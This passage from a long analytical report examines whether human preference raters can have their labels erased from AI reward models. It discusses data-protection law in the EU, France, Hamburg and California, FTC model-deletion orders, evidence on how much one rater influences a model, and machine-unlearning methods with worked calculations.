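Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that no language model contains personal data because of how the models store what they learn. Training splits text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The parameters record how tokens tend to follow one another across the whole training set. In the cases where the Court of Justice found personal data, such as IP addresses and exam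 answers, the information pointed to a particular person. HmbBfDI sees no such link in tokens or the relationships between them.

Researchers have made models reproduce training text, which seems to count against this view. The authority replies that such attacks require expertise, money and usually access to the training data for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany. They would then not be among the means that the law takes into account. On this view, people can exercise their rights over training data and over what a chatbot receives and produces, but not over the model itself.

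The EDPB's opinion is hard to reconcile with that. The board holds that information can relate to a person even when encoded, and that people sometimes obtain personal data from models with reasonable effort or by accident. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The argument from fragments seems weak, because a computer file also stores a name as pieces that mean nothing alone, and what matters is whether someone can reassemble the name.

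Hamburg and the EDPB disagree, but their approaches would probably lead to the same conclusions about raters' data. An ordinary reward model would hold no personal data in Hamburg's view and probably none under the EDPB's test. A stored rater profile would probably be personal data under both approaches, because a list of weights filed under one rater's code has the targeted link to a person that Hamburg says tokens lack.

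California law takes the opposite view to Hamburg's. Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, amends the state's privacy act, the CCPA. Under the amended act, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", which include AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A memo from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), shows that the bill already had this wording by early July. An earlier version had named the model weights of neural networks, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

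Replacing "weights" with "systems" made the law less clear. Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the statute does not define "system", which can include filters and a user interface as well as the model. They also describe an August 2024 legislative analysis that lists ways to comply with a deletion request. A company could filter the system's inputs and outputs, exclude the person's information from training data, fine-tune the model, or alter its parameters directly. Legislators seem to have worried mainly about what a system might disclose.

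A rater would therefore have to show that the system can output information about them. A single score for an answer hardly counts as such information, but a per-rater profile does, because the CCPA expressly covers inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences.

Raters who work through a vendor face another obstacle in California. At a legislative hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Maureen Mahoney testified that the deletion right applies only to information a business collected directly from the consumer. An AI company that receives labels from a vendor may not have collected them directly from the rater, so the right might not cover them. The bill discussed at the hearing would have widened the right.

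### Retraining under the French guidance

If a model does contain a rater's personal data, the company has to respond. The most detailed official advice on how to do so is *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, from the French regulator, the CNIL, dated 5 January 2026. It follows the EDPB in applying people's rights to any model that is not anonymous.

The first difficulty is finding the person in the model. The CNIL accepts that a company generally cannot work out everything a neural network has memorised about one individual, and a company that demonstrates this can rely on the Article 11 exception. It should then invite the person to supply more information, such as prompts that make a chatbot reveal their data. A rater could hardly do this, because nobody outside the company can normally query an internal reward model, and a rater who only clicked has no text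 to look for. If the company still holds the labels under the rater's code, it could at least begin its search with those labels.

Once the company has found the data, the CNIL asks whether the remedy would be proportionate. On one side is the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do. On the other is the practical difficulty and cost of removing it, including the computing, the staff time and the environmental burden. The CNIL gives two examples:

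- A public figure asks a developer to remove them from a large language model that informs users about public roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- A person finds that an insurer's model reveals how much they received for a claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

A rater's case differs from both examples. A vote on two answers about a tax form is less sensitive than an insurance payout, though a vote on answers about abortion may not be. The cost of retraining the reward model is also lower than the cost in the first example, because training on preference labels takes a small fraction of the computing that built the underlying language model. Repeating the chatbot's training costs more. A regulator could therefore find it proportionate to retrain the reward model but not the chatbot.

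The CNIL allows companies to save money by handling many requests in one retraining run, but the usual deadline still applies. The deadline for a request that arrives on 1 June is 1 July, or 1 September if the company qualifies for the two-month extension and tells the person. If the next retraining is later than that, the company may use filters in the meantime.

Some developers already retrain reward models often enough to meet that timetable. Meta trained a new one about once a month in late 2024. Leaving out a rater's labels would add little to the cost of the next scheduled run. But the older reward model would already have shaped any chatbot in service, which would keep running until the company replaced it.

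Retraining also leaves existing copies of the old model unchanged, and people may keep using them. The CNIL expects a provider to supply an updated model and, if necessary, to require its customers by contract to use only versions that it regularly updates. The provider should also encourage anyone who holds an earlier copy to delete it. A provider can enforce such a contract far more easily against a paying customer than against strangers who have downloaded open weights.

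### Why a filter does nothing for a rater

When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL falls back on filtering the system's outputs. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blocklist of the people who made requests. A blocklist could help someone work out who is on it, and, as Francis and colleagues note, the company has to keep a person's information to screen for it.

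Filters make sense for the insurance claimant because there is text to block. A rater's influence, however, is a change in how likely the chatbot is to give each answer. In the earlier example, one rater's ten labels made answer A more likely relative to answer B. Neither answer mentions the rater, so a filter that searches for the rater's name would block neither.

Blocking answer A would not undo the rater's influence either. When choosing between the two answers, the chatbot now gives A about 98% of the time, up from the roughly 90% it would have given without those ten labels. To reproduce how it would have behaved without the labels, a filter would have to replace about one in twelve A answers, chosen at random, with B.

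The company could calculate that fraction only if it knew what the model would have done without the rater's labels, and it would need to know the same for every other prompt the labels affected. The reliable way to find out is to train a model without those labels, and a company that has done so no longer needs the filter.

### Is there a right to retraining?

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether someone can insist on retraining when a filter falls short. *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure in AI supply chains by Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), quotes Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17. They reason that Article 17 requires erasure, and that retraining the whole model is the only current method with a theoretical guarantee of achieving it.

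The wording of Article 17 partly supports them. Its first paragraph has no exception for cost. The second paragraph mentions cost, but only as a limit on how far a company must go to inform others who hold data it has published. Francis and colleagues report that an EDPB task force has also warned that companies cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance.

The second step of the argument is weaker. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that exact unlearning algorithms also provide a formal guarantee, and some retrain only part of a model. If one of them works for a given reward model, the rater may be entitled to the result but not to a particular method. The argument also applies only if the model contains personal data about the person asking.

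The CNIL reaches its different conclusion by balancing the person's rights against the company's freedom to conduct a business. It treats the right to erasure as essentially a consequence of the right to object, under which a company may refuse if it has compelling reasons. That reasoning fits a public figure whose data a developer scraped on the basis of legitimate interest better than it fits a rater who consented. Article 17(1) makes withdrawal of consent a separate ground for erasure, and under that ground the company cannot cite compelling reasons to refuse. A rater whose data really is in the model therefore has a better claim to retraining than the CNIL's example suggests, although a court might still read a proportionality limit into the law.

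Hutson and colleagues would go further in principle. They argue that a company which must stop processing someone's data should also stop that data from affecting how a deployed model operates. They do not think a single request should normally force a company to delete a whole model, and they suggest that regulators might accept reasonable efforts and periodic updates. This reading would help raters more than any other, because it would cover their data's influence on a model as well as the information itself. But it stretches the text of the GDPR, which regulates the processing of personal data rather than its influence.

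Practitioners have largely settled on a simpler approach, which Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, describes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. When a request arrives, privacy teams delete the person's source data wherever the company stores it and exclude that person from future training runs, fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops, but they do not change existing models. Kota defends this approach, called prospective exclusion, as the most honest answer available. A company can guarantee that it has left a record out of the next run and let an auditor check, but it cannot yet promise as much about removing a record's effect from a finished model.

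Kota argues that retraining would do little for a person's privacy if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. This is because the person's influence is already diluted across billions of parameters. If any of these conditions fails, the company should reconsider a planned refresh of the model.

That is a reasonable argument about privacy, but a much weaker reply to a rater who objects to having shaped the product, because an effect can be spread across billions of parameters and still be large. The condition about single requests also matters when many raters withdraw. If 500 raters leave a vendor after a pay dispute and all withdraw consent, no one request justifies retraining, but together they might account for a large share of the labels. A company that judged each request in isolation would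 never retrain.

Grasshoff and colleagues similarly worry that if regulators interpret the CNIL's approach too broadly, companies could avoid requests altogether by arguing that they cannot identify anyone inside their models.

Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested prospective exclusion in an enforcement case. Ireland is a likely place for the first test, because its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews five years of its AI supervision. It has chapters on subjects including the right to object, transparency, legal basis and children, but none on erasure. The DPC's summary of the review, *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), counts about 180 AI products and services and reports that most engagements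 ended in recommendations. It does not include erasure from a trained model among its highlighted findings. The review covers supervision, which the DPC keeps separate from complaints and formal inquiries, and a dispute with an individual rater would more likely begin as a complaint.

The Irish regulator has had more success before training starts. On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access. It also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. Its statement does not cover data already used to train a model.

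### When regulators order a company to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes forced companies to destroy trained models. The best-known examples come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces the federal law on children's online privacy. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what a company gained from data it should not have used.

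| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Face-recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from that data |
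| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face-recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Models and algorithms derived from shoppers' images |
| Avast, 2024 | The security company sold browsing data after promising to protect users from tracking | Products and algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot derived from the data |

These orders show that a regulator can act against a model as well as a dataset, and none of them depended on whether the model contained anyone's personal data. In that respect they come closer than the GDPR's right to erasure to addressing the data's influence on the model. But the FTC acted because it believed the companies had broken the law in how they collected, used or kept the data. A rater who gives valid consent and later changes their mind isn't claiming that the company broke the law.

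EU regulators have a similar power. According to the EDPB, a regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully or temporarily limit processing. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator should consider whether retraining would solve the problem. It can also take into account the risk to the people affected, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data involved, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible.

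The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. The regulator can still act against the training itself. If the model contains personal data and another company deploys it, that company should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. A business that builds on another developer's reward model could therefore face questions about raters it never dealt with.

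A regulator cannot use these powers merely because a rater has withdrawn consent, since Article 7(3) keeps the earlier training lawful. If the consent was invalid from the start, however, the rater could complain that the company trained the model unlawfully, and the regulator could consider ordering retraining or deletion. Ordering the company to delete a whole chatbot over one person's labels would almost certainly be disproportionate, but such an order is easier to imagine if the company had collected all its labels under a defective consent form.

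Everalbum's case comes closest to a rater's withdrawal, because its users had chosen to upload their photos and part of the case concerned what the company did after they left. Everalbum had told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC it kept them indefinitely. On the same reasoning, a US vendor or AI company could face a deception claim if it promises to remove a departing rater's labels from its models and then deletes only the stored records.

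## How much difference does one rater make?

If a company deletes only a rater's stored records, the rater's loss depends on how much their data still influences the model. No published study has compared a commercial chatbot trained with and without one real rater's data. The available evidence is indirect and comes from raters' shares of the data, tests on raters whom developers left out of training, and experiments that trace or alter a small part of the labels.

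### Shares of the data

InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, so the average contractor supplied about 2.5% of the data. Together they ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, or about 825 prompts each if each prompt went to one contractor. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the average contractor would have produced roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons.

In projects that recruit volunteers or survey participants, each person does a much smaller share of the work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public effort to build an open chatbot dataset with more than 13,500 volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the answers. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts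 was.

Averages can mislead because a few people often produce most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Anthropic first checked, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of its data on helpful and harmless answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a similar concentration in a related project that paid people to provoke harmful answers from language models.

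| Project | Raters | Data | Average share | Most active raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | 2.5% | not reported |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | not reported | about 162,000 comparisons | not known | about 20 gave 80% at an early check, or 4% each |
| Anthropic, red teaming | 324 | conversations | 0.3% | about 50 gave 80%, or 1.6% each |
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | 461,292 quality ratings | 0.007% | a few "power users" gave a significant share |
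| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 scored answers | 0.07% | not reported |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 15,000 harm ratings | 1% | everyone gave the same number |

Anthropic continued working with crowdworkers it had picked from its most prolific group. If each kept a 4% share, one person would have supplied about 6,500 of the final comparisons.

These figures describe research projects and older models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Someone who rates answers for a vendor today usually cannot work out their share of the data.

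Developers may not count all labels equally, so knowing a rater's share of the labels would not be enough to determine that rater's effect on the reward model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes adjusting for each rater's estimated reliability. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, those estimates ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 within a small group of raters. With this kind of adjustment, two people who gave the same number of labels could affect the model quite differently.

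### Predicting raters left out of training

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of how much a reward model depends on which people trained it. They split the InstructGPT contractors into five groups and trained five reward models, each with a different group left out. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time.

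When about eight of 40 people were absent from the training data, the model became roughly three percentage points worse at predicting those eight people's preferences. If only one person is absent, accuracy for that person should usually drop less, because 39 colleagues remain instead of 32. The other contractors' data could apparently have supplied most of what the reward model learned from any one contractor.

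The result is a limited guide to withdrawal. OpenAI had selected the contractors with a screening test and trained them on the same detailed instructions, which probably made their ratings more alike. Accuracy is also an average over many comparisons, so two reward models can be equally accurate and still rank particular answers differently. Training a chatbot on their scores can magnify small differences.

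More recent work has studied how much labels depend on who gives them, but hasn't repeated this test. Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or about 7% when they allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. They note that the 2% is low partly because the prompts were chosen to range from harmless to plainly dangerous. Still, people with very different backgrounds seem to agree broadly on which prompts are worse.

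*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) considers a much larger change, in which new people relabel a whole dataset. Pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Because earlier research found that people disagree more than models do, the paper estimates that new human raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This estimate is extrapolated from models to people. It also assumes that every rater is replaced, so one person's departure would change far fewer labels.

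### Tracing the effect of particular labels

Retraining a reward model once for every rater would be expensive. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or slightly less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For a label d, they calculate

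I(d) = −∇L(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The last term, ∇ℓ(d, θ), describes how the label's loss changes with each parameter, which determines the direction in which training on that label moves the parameters. The matrix H measures the curvature of the loss over all the training data. The greater the curvature, the less one label can shift the parameters. The first term describes how the loss on a separate set of test comparisons changes with the parameters. If I(d) is positive, giving the label more weight would make the model worse on those comparisons.

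The formula extends from a label to a rater. In a dataset of N labels, each one carries a weight of 1/N, and withdrawal reduces the weight of the rater's labels to zero. The change in the average test loss is therefore roughly

change ≈ −(1/N) · (the sum of I(d) over all the rater's labels)

with L taken as the average test loss. A sum can be small even when a rater gave many labels, because labels that pull in opposite directions cancel out. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the rater's share grows, since it assumes a small change.

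Min and colleagues studied labels and simulated raters, so they do not report how much difference any real person made. Their results show that influence is spread unevenly. They used influence scores to find the 100 labels in Anthropic's data that most hurt a reward model's performance on test pairs where the shorter answer was better. People who checked these labels judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

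Influence scores depend heavily on the choice of test comparisons. In a separate trial, the researchers planted biased labels and tried to find them by their influence scores. The method scored 0.80 with well-matched test comparisons and 0.62 with comparisons from another dataset, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater may strongly influence how the model scores long answers but have almost no effect on how it scores medical ones, so a company that gave raters a single number for their influence would be hiding its choice of what to measure.

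Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. For 100,000 labels and a model with eight billion parameters, preparation took about 11 hours and scoring took 92 seconds. But the method relies on approximations whose error may grow with the size of the model, and exact calculations on large language models require too much computation to serve as a check. The method also measures only the effect on the reward model, not on the chatbot.

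### What a few percent of the labels can do

In the same study, Min and colleagues measured this more directly by altering a small share of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and retraining the reward model.

When 6.56% of the labels changed to favour longer answers, the model's accuracy on test pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer fell from 58.5% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. When 4.17% changed to favour flattering answers, accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the less flattering answer fell from 62.6% to 55.6%. That drop amounts to 12 of only 171 pairs, so it could partly be chance. Accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the more flattering answer did not change.

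The experiment reversed 4.17% of the labels, close to the 4% that one of Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers supplied. That person's withdrawal would probably have a smaller effect, for two reasons. First, reversing a label has about twice the effect of deleting it, because it takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other. Second, the reversed labels all pushed in the same direction, while most of a real rater's labels resemble everyone else's. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. If a worker who supplied 4% of the labels disagreed with colleagues the other 37% of the time, the dissenting labels would make up only about 1.5% of the data, and they would not all point the same way.

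The experiment suggests that a prolific rater with one strong and unusual preference, such as a liking for flattery, could noticeably shift a reward model on that point while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

### Do 18.6% of harm labels flip?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure for PluriHarms, a dataset with 150 prompts and 100 raters. Filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

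The researchers counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a single theme, such as self-harm, compared with their scores on a random sample of all the prompts they had rated. They split the raters at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew panels of five from each half and from the whole group, and took a majority vote. Panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict from whole-group panels on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11.

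Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The published figure seems to add the two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but filtering out the inconsistent raters corresponds only to the 17. The paper also reports a 13-point shift in the average harm rating on a 100-point scale. This is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

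Whichever figure is right, the filter removes about 50 people, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing one. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

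One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical participant gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical pairs they rated. Some of any rater's influence is therefore due to chance. Random labels also tend to cancel out, so an erratic rater has less lasting influence than a consistent one who gave the same number of labels.

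### Where one person counts for more

One rater matters most where few others have judged anything similar. In PRISM, the average participant supplied less than 0.1% of the scores. But when Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts that asked essentially the same thing, the group for "Does God exist?" contained 14 participants, seven religious and seven irreligious. Each made up about 7% of that group, a hundred times their share of the whole dataset.

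A rater with a small share of the data can also have a large influence in specialist work and less common languages. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English. If one contractor had handled most of the Spanish prompts, that person would have determined almost alone how the reward model scored Spanish answers, with an overall share still near 2.5%. Similarly, a developer that hires three cardiologists to compare medical answers depends heavily on each of them. If one withdraws, the model may rely on what it learned from general raters, who cannot easily tell a sound answer from one that is merely plausible.

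Small panels make individuals important too. Suppose five people vote on whether a prompt is harmful and the developer trains on the majority's verdict. One person's vote decides the result only when the other four split two against two. If each of the four would vote "harmful" with probability p, the chance of that is

6 · p² · (1 − p)²

In a panel of five, one vote decides the result 37.5% of the time when people are evenly split on a prompt, and about 5% of the time when 90% of people would call it harmful. In a panel of 101, one vote decides the result about 8% of the time when people are evenly split, but only about once in 77,000 times when 70% of people agree. An individual's vote therefore matters mainly on borderline prompts that few people have judged.

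The reward model is worst at predicting the labels of raters who hold a minority view, so each of those labels changes the model more during training than other labels do. Even so, the chatbot may rarely give the answers those raters preferred.

### When people who share a view leave together

The number of people who withdraw matters less than whether they resemble one another. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 raters each compare the same two answers to a political question, and 480 prefer A while 520 prefer B. The table uses the formulas from the earlier 100-comparison example, with β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer.

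| Who withdraws | Votes left for A and B | Reward model's probability for B | Chatbot's probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 480 and 520 | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| One supporter of B | 480 and 519 | 52.0% | 68.6% |
| 100 people, evenly from both sides | 432 and 468 | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| 100 supporters of B | 480 and 420 | 46.7% | 20.8% |

One rater's withdrawal has a barely visible effect. In the earlier example, withdrawals that match the overall split change nothing, but when 100 people who agree with each other leave, the chatbot switches to the other answer. The effect would be less clear-cut in a real system, which learns from many different questions, but the direction would be the same.

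The people most affected are the 420 supporters of B who did not withdraw. They agreed to help train the model and now have a chatbot that usually gives the answer they rejected. Users who share their view also usually get that answer, and they had no say in the training.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* offers the closest real evidence. Kirk and colleagues let different groups of participants choose their favourite of the 21 models, then measured how well the choice suited everyone else. Groups of ten made worse choices for the population than groups of 100. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to be worse off. The model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the US population slightly better on average than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but it suited non-white people less well. Participants chose between finished models rather than training one,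 so the size of the effect may differ.

Given that last result, a company that retrains after a walkout would need to check satisfaction separately for the group that lost its raters. Average satisfaction could stay the same, or even rise, while the model gets worse for that group.

The company could also restore the original balance by counting each label from the remaining supporters of B 1.24 times. But it would have to know who holds which view, which for political or religious questions means keeping sensitive data about the people who stayed. Each remaining supporter of B would also have more influence, so a later withdrawal by any of them would matter more.

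Reweighting creates a further problem for the 100 people who left, because it would return the model to roughly where it was before they withdrew. If any of them left because they did not want their opinions to help the company, the company would now get the same help from other people's labels.

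## Can one rater's influence be removed from a reward model?

The surest way to remove a rater's influence from a reward model is to train a new one without that rater's labels. Machine unlearning methods try to use less computation by changing the trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. Developers can make this easier by splitting the data among several models before training, but that doesn't help a company that has already trained one model on everyone's labels.

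### What counts as removal

The company trained its reward model on a set of labels D, which includes the rater's labels S. The training procedure A produced the current model, A(D), and retraining on the remaining labels, D∖S, would produce A(D∖S). Training shuffles the labels and sets some starting weights at random, so A(D∖S) could be any of a range of models, some more likely than others. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as A(D∖S).

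Approximate unlearning only has to come close. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition of closeness, which they take from *Descent-to-Delete* (2020). A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these hold for every set R of possible models:

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

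When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. When ε is 1 and δ is zero, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. An outsider who starts with even odds on whether the company retrained or unlearned could become at most 73% sure by inspecting the model. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 52%. A nonzero δ allows a small probability that the limit fails. Many approximate methods have no proved ε or δ, and their developers rely on tests instead.

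Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show with a small example in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that a model's weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the removed data. To adapt their example to a reward model, suppose only one rater ever judged answers in Latin. Without that rater, a reward model that keeps unused weights at zero would give no weight to a feature that detects Latin. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.001, the scores barely differ from those of a retrained model, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that somebody judged Latin answers.

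A reward model can predict a rater's choices without having trained on their labels. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. A rater's withdrawal calls for untraining. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters left out of training 69.6% of the time, so even after perfect untraining, a model would probably still predict the rater's choice on about seven pairs in ten. A rater who hopes the model will stop favouring the kinds of answer they chose may well be disappointed.

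### Retraining from scratch

To retrain, the company must have kept everyone else's labels. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) describes this requirement as the method's main drawback. The company also needs the training settings, the language model the reward model started from, and the codes that show which labels came from the rater.

That starting model can itself contain the rater's influence. Suppose a developer built its reward model from last year's chatbot, which the rater's earlier labels had helped to train. Retraining from that chatbot would preserve some of the influence the developer wants to remove. The developer would have to start from a model that predates the rater's first label.

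Researchers usually justify unlearning by the money and computation that retraining would take. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. Training a reward model takes far less money and computation.

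Computing cost is a weak excuse for not retraining a single reward model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with eight billion parameters, one pass through 100,000 comparisons, with 500 tokens for each answer and its prompt, takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. By a rough calculation, an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in under four hours, at a rental cost of perhaps $10. On the same assumptions, the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork team's final reward models would take just under 900 chip-hours, or a few thousand dollars. Larger models cost proportionally more, and staff still have to test the result.

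Retraining a reward model without one rater's labels also changes it in ways unrelated to that rater. Hayes and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data can end up with quite different weights. Networks with very different weights can even compute the same function. A company therefore cannot judge a removal by comparing weights. Comparing the scores of one old model and one new model is also unreliable. If the two disagree on 3% of pairs, the company needs to know how often two models trained on identical labels would disagree, because that could also be 3%.

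To isolate the rater's influence, the company would have to train several models with the labels and several without, then compare the two groups. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly distinguishes between comparing an unlearned model with the original, which measures how much the model has changed, and comparing it with a range of retrained models, which tests whether it has changed in the right way.

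### A one-step correction

When withdrawals arrive every week, a company may prefer to estimate where retraining would lead and move the model there directly. At the end of training, the pulls of all the labels balance. Without the rater's labels, the remaining ones pull the parameters in some direction, and how far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the loss. A step of Newton's method, a standard technique for finding the lowest point of a function, combines these two quantities:

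θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ · (the sum of ∇ℓ(d, θ) over the rater's labels d)

The symbols mean the same as in the influence-function formula, except that H, the Hessian matrix, now measures the curvature of the total loss on the remaining labels. This correction changes the model, whereas influence functions only predict the effect of removing a label.

In the earlier 100-comparison example, the reward gap was 0.405 and one rater supplied ten of the 60 votes for A. The model gives A a probability of 0.6, so each of the rater's labels has a gradient of −0.4, and together they come to −4. Each of the 90 remaining labels contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the curvature, for a total of 21.6. The corrected gap is

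0.405 − 4/21.6 = 0.220

Retraining would give a gap of ln(50/40) = 0.223. The rater's labels had raised the gap by 0.182, and the correction removes that effect with an error of 0.003. Repeating the step from the corrected value gives 0.2231, which matches retraining to four decimal places.

The error arises because the formula treats curvature as constant, although it changes as the gap moves. Removing more labels therefore increases the error quickly. If the rater had given 30 of the 60 votes for A, the correction would produce a gap of −0.309, while retraining would produce −0.288. This error is about seven times as large, from removing three times as many labels.

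### When the correction comes with a guarantee

Even an error of 0.003 can reveal which option the removed votes favored. Someone who knows the other 90 votes can calculate that retraining would give 0.223, see that the company's model has 0.220, and infer that the company removed votes for A.

Guo and colleagues hide this clue with noise. Before training, they add a random term, b · θ, to the loss, which pulls the parameters slightly in a random direction. At a gap of 0.220, the remaining 90 labels still exert a pull of 0.064. Retraining would have produced exactly that gap if b had been 0.064. When b is typically much larger than that, an observer cannot tell whether the gap came from a correction or from the random value of b.

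The required noise depends on ε′, a proved upper limit on the leftover pull. If b follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of c · ε′/ε, the method achieves (ε, δ) certified removal with

δ = 1.5 · exp(−c²/2)

If 0.064 were such a limit, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in 10,000 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.28. This noise would typically shift the gap by about 0.01, much less than the 0.182 that came from the rater.

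This method can work on a reward model if the developer trains only its final layer. The score is then r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where the network that produces the list of features φ stays fixed and only the weights θ change. Each label contributes the loss

−log σ( θ · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)] )

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference between two lists of features as its input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. Fixing the features makes those differences linear in θ, which the proof by Guo and colleagues requires. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses a comparable set-up, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to numerical representations of prompts and answers. The guarantee has several conditions:

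- The loss must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a penalty on large weights so that it has a single lowest point.
- The feature differences must have a limited length, which a developer can ensure by rescaling them.
- The developer must have added the random term before training.
- The features must come from public data or from a network trained with differential privacy. If the rater's labels helped to train the feature network, correcting θ leaves their influence in φ.

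An ordinary reward model fails the third condition because its developer had no reason to add a random term. Other methods add the noise after the Newton step. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) analyses a version in which the noise grows with the square of the share of data removed. Removing a rater who supplied 4% of the labels would take 16 times as much noise as removing one who supplied 1%, and the noise makes the scores less accurate for everyone. A prolific rater might therefore be easier to remove with the method in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), which still works quickly when the original and retrained solutions are far apart. Its guarantee also covers logistic regression on fixed features.

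Guo and colleagues tested their method on a task close to reward modelling, in which a simple classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier used features from RoBERTa, a publicly trained language model. Removing a review took 0.07 seconds, while retraining the classifier took 61.5 seconds.

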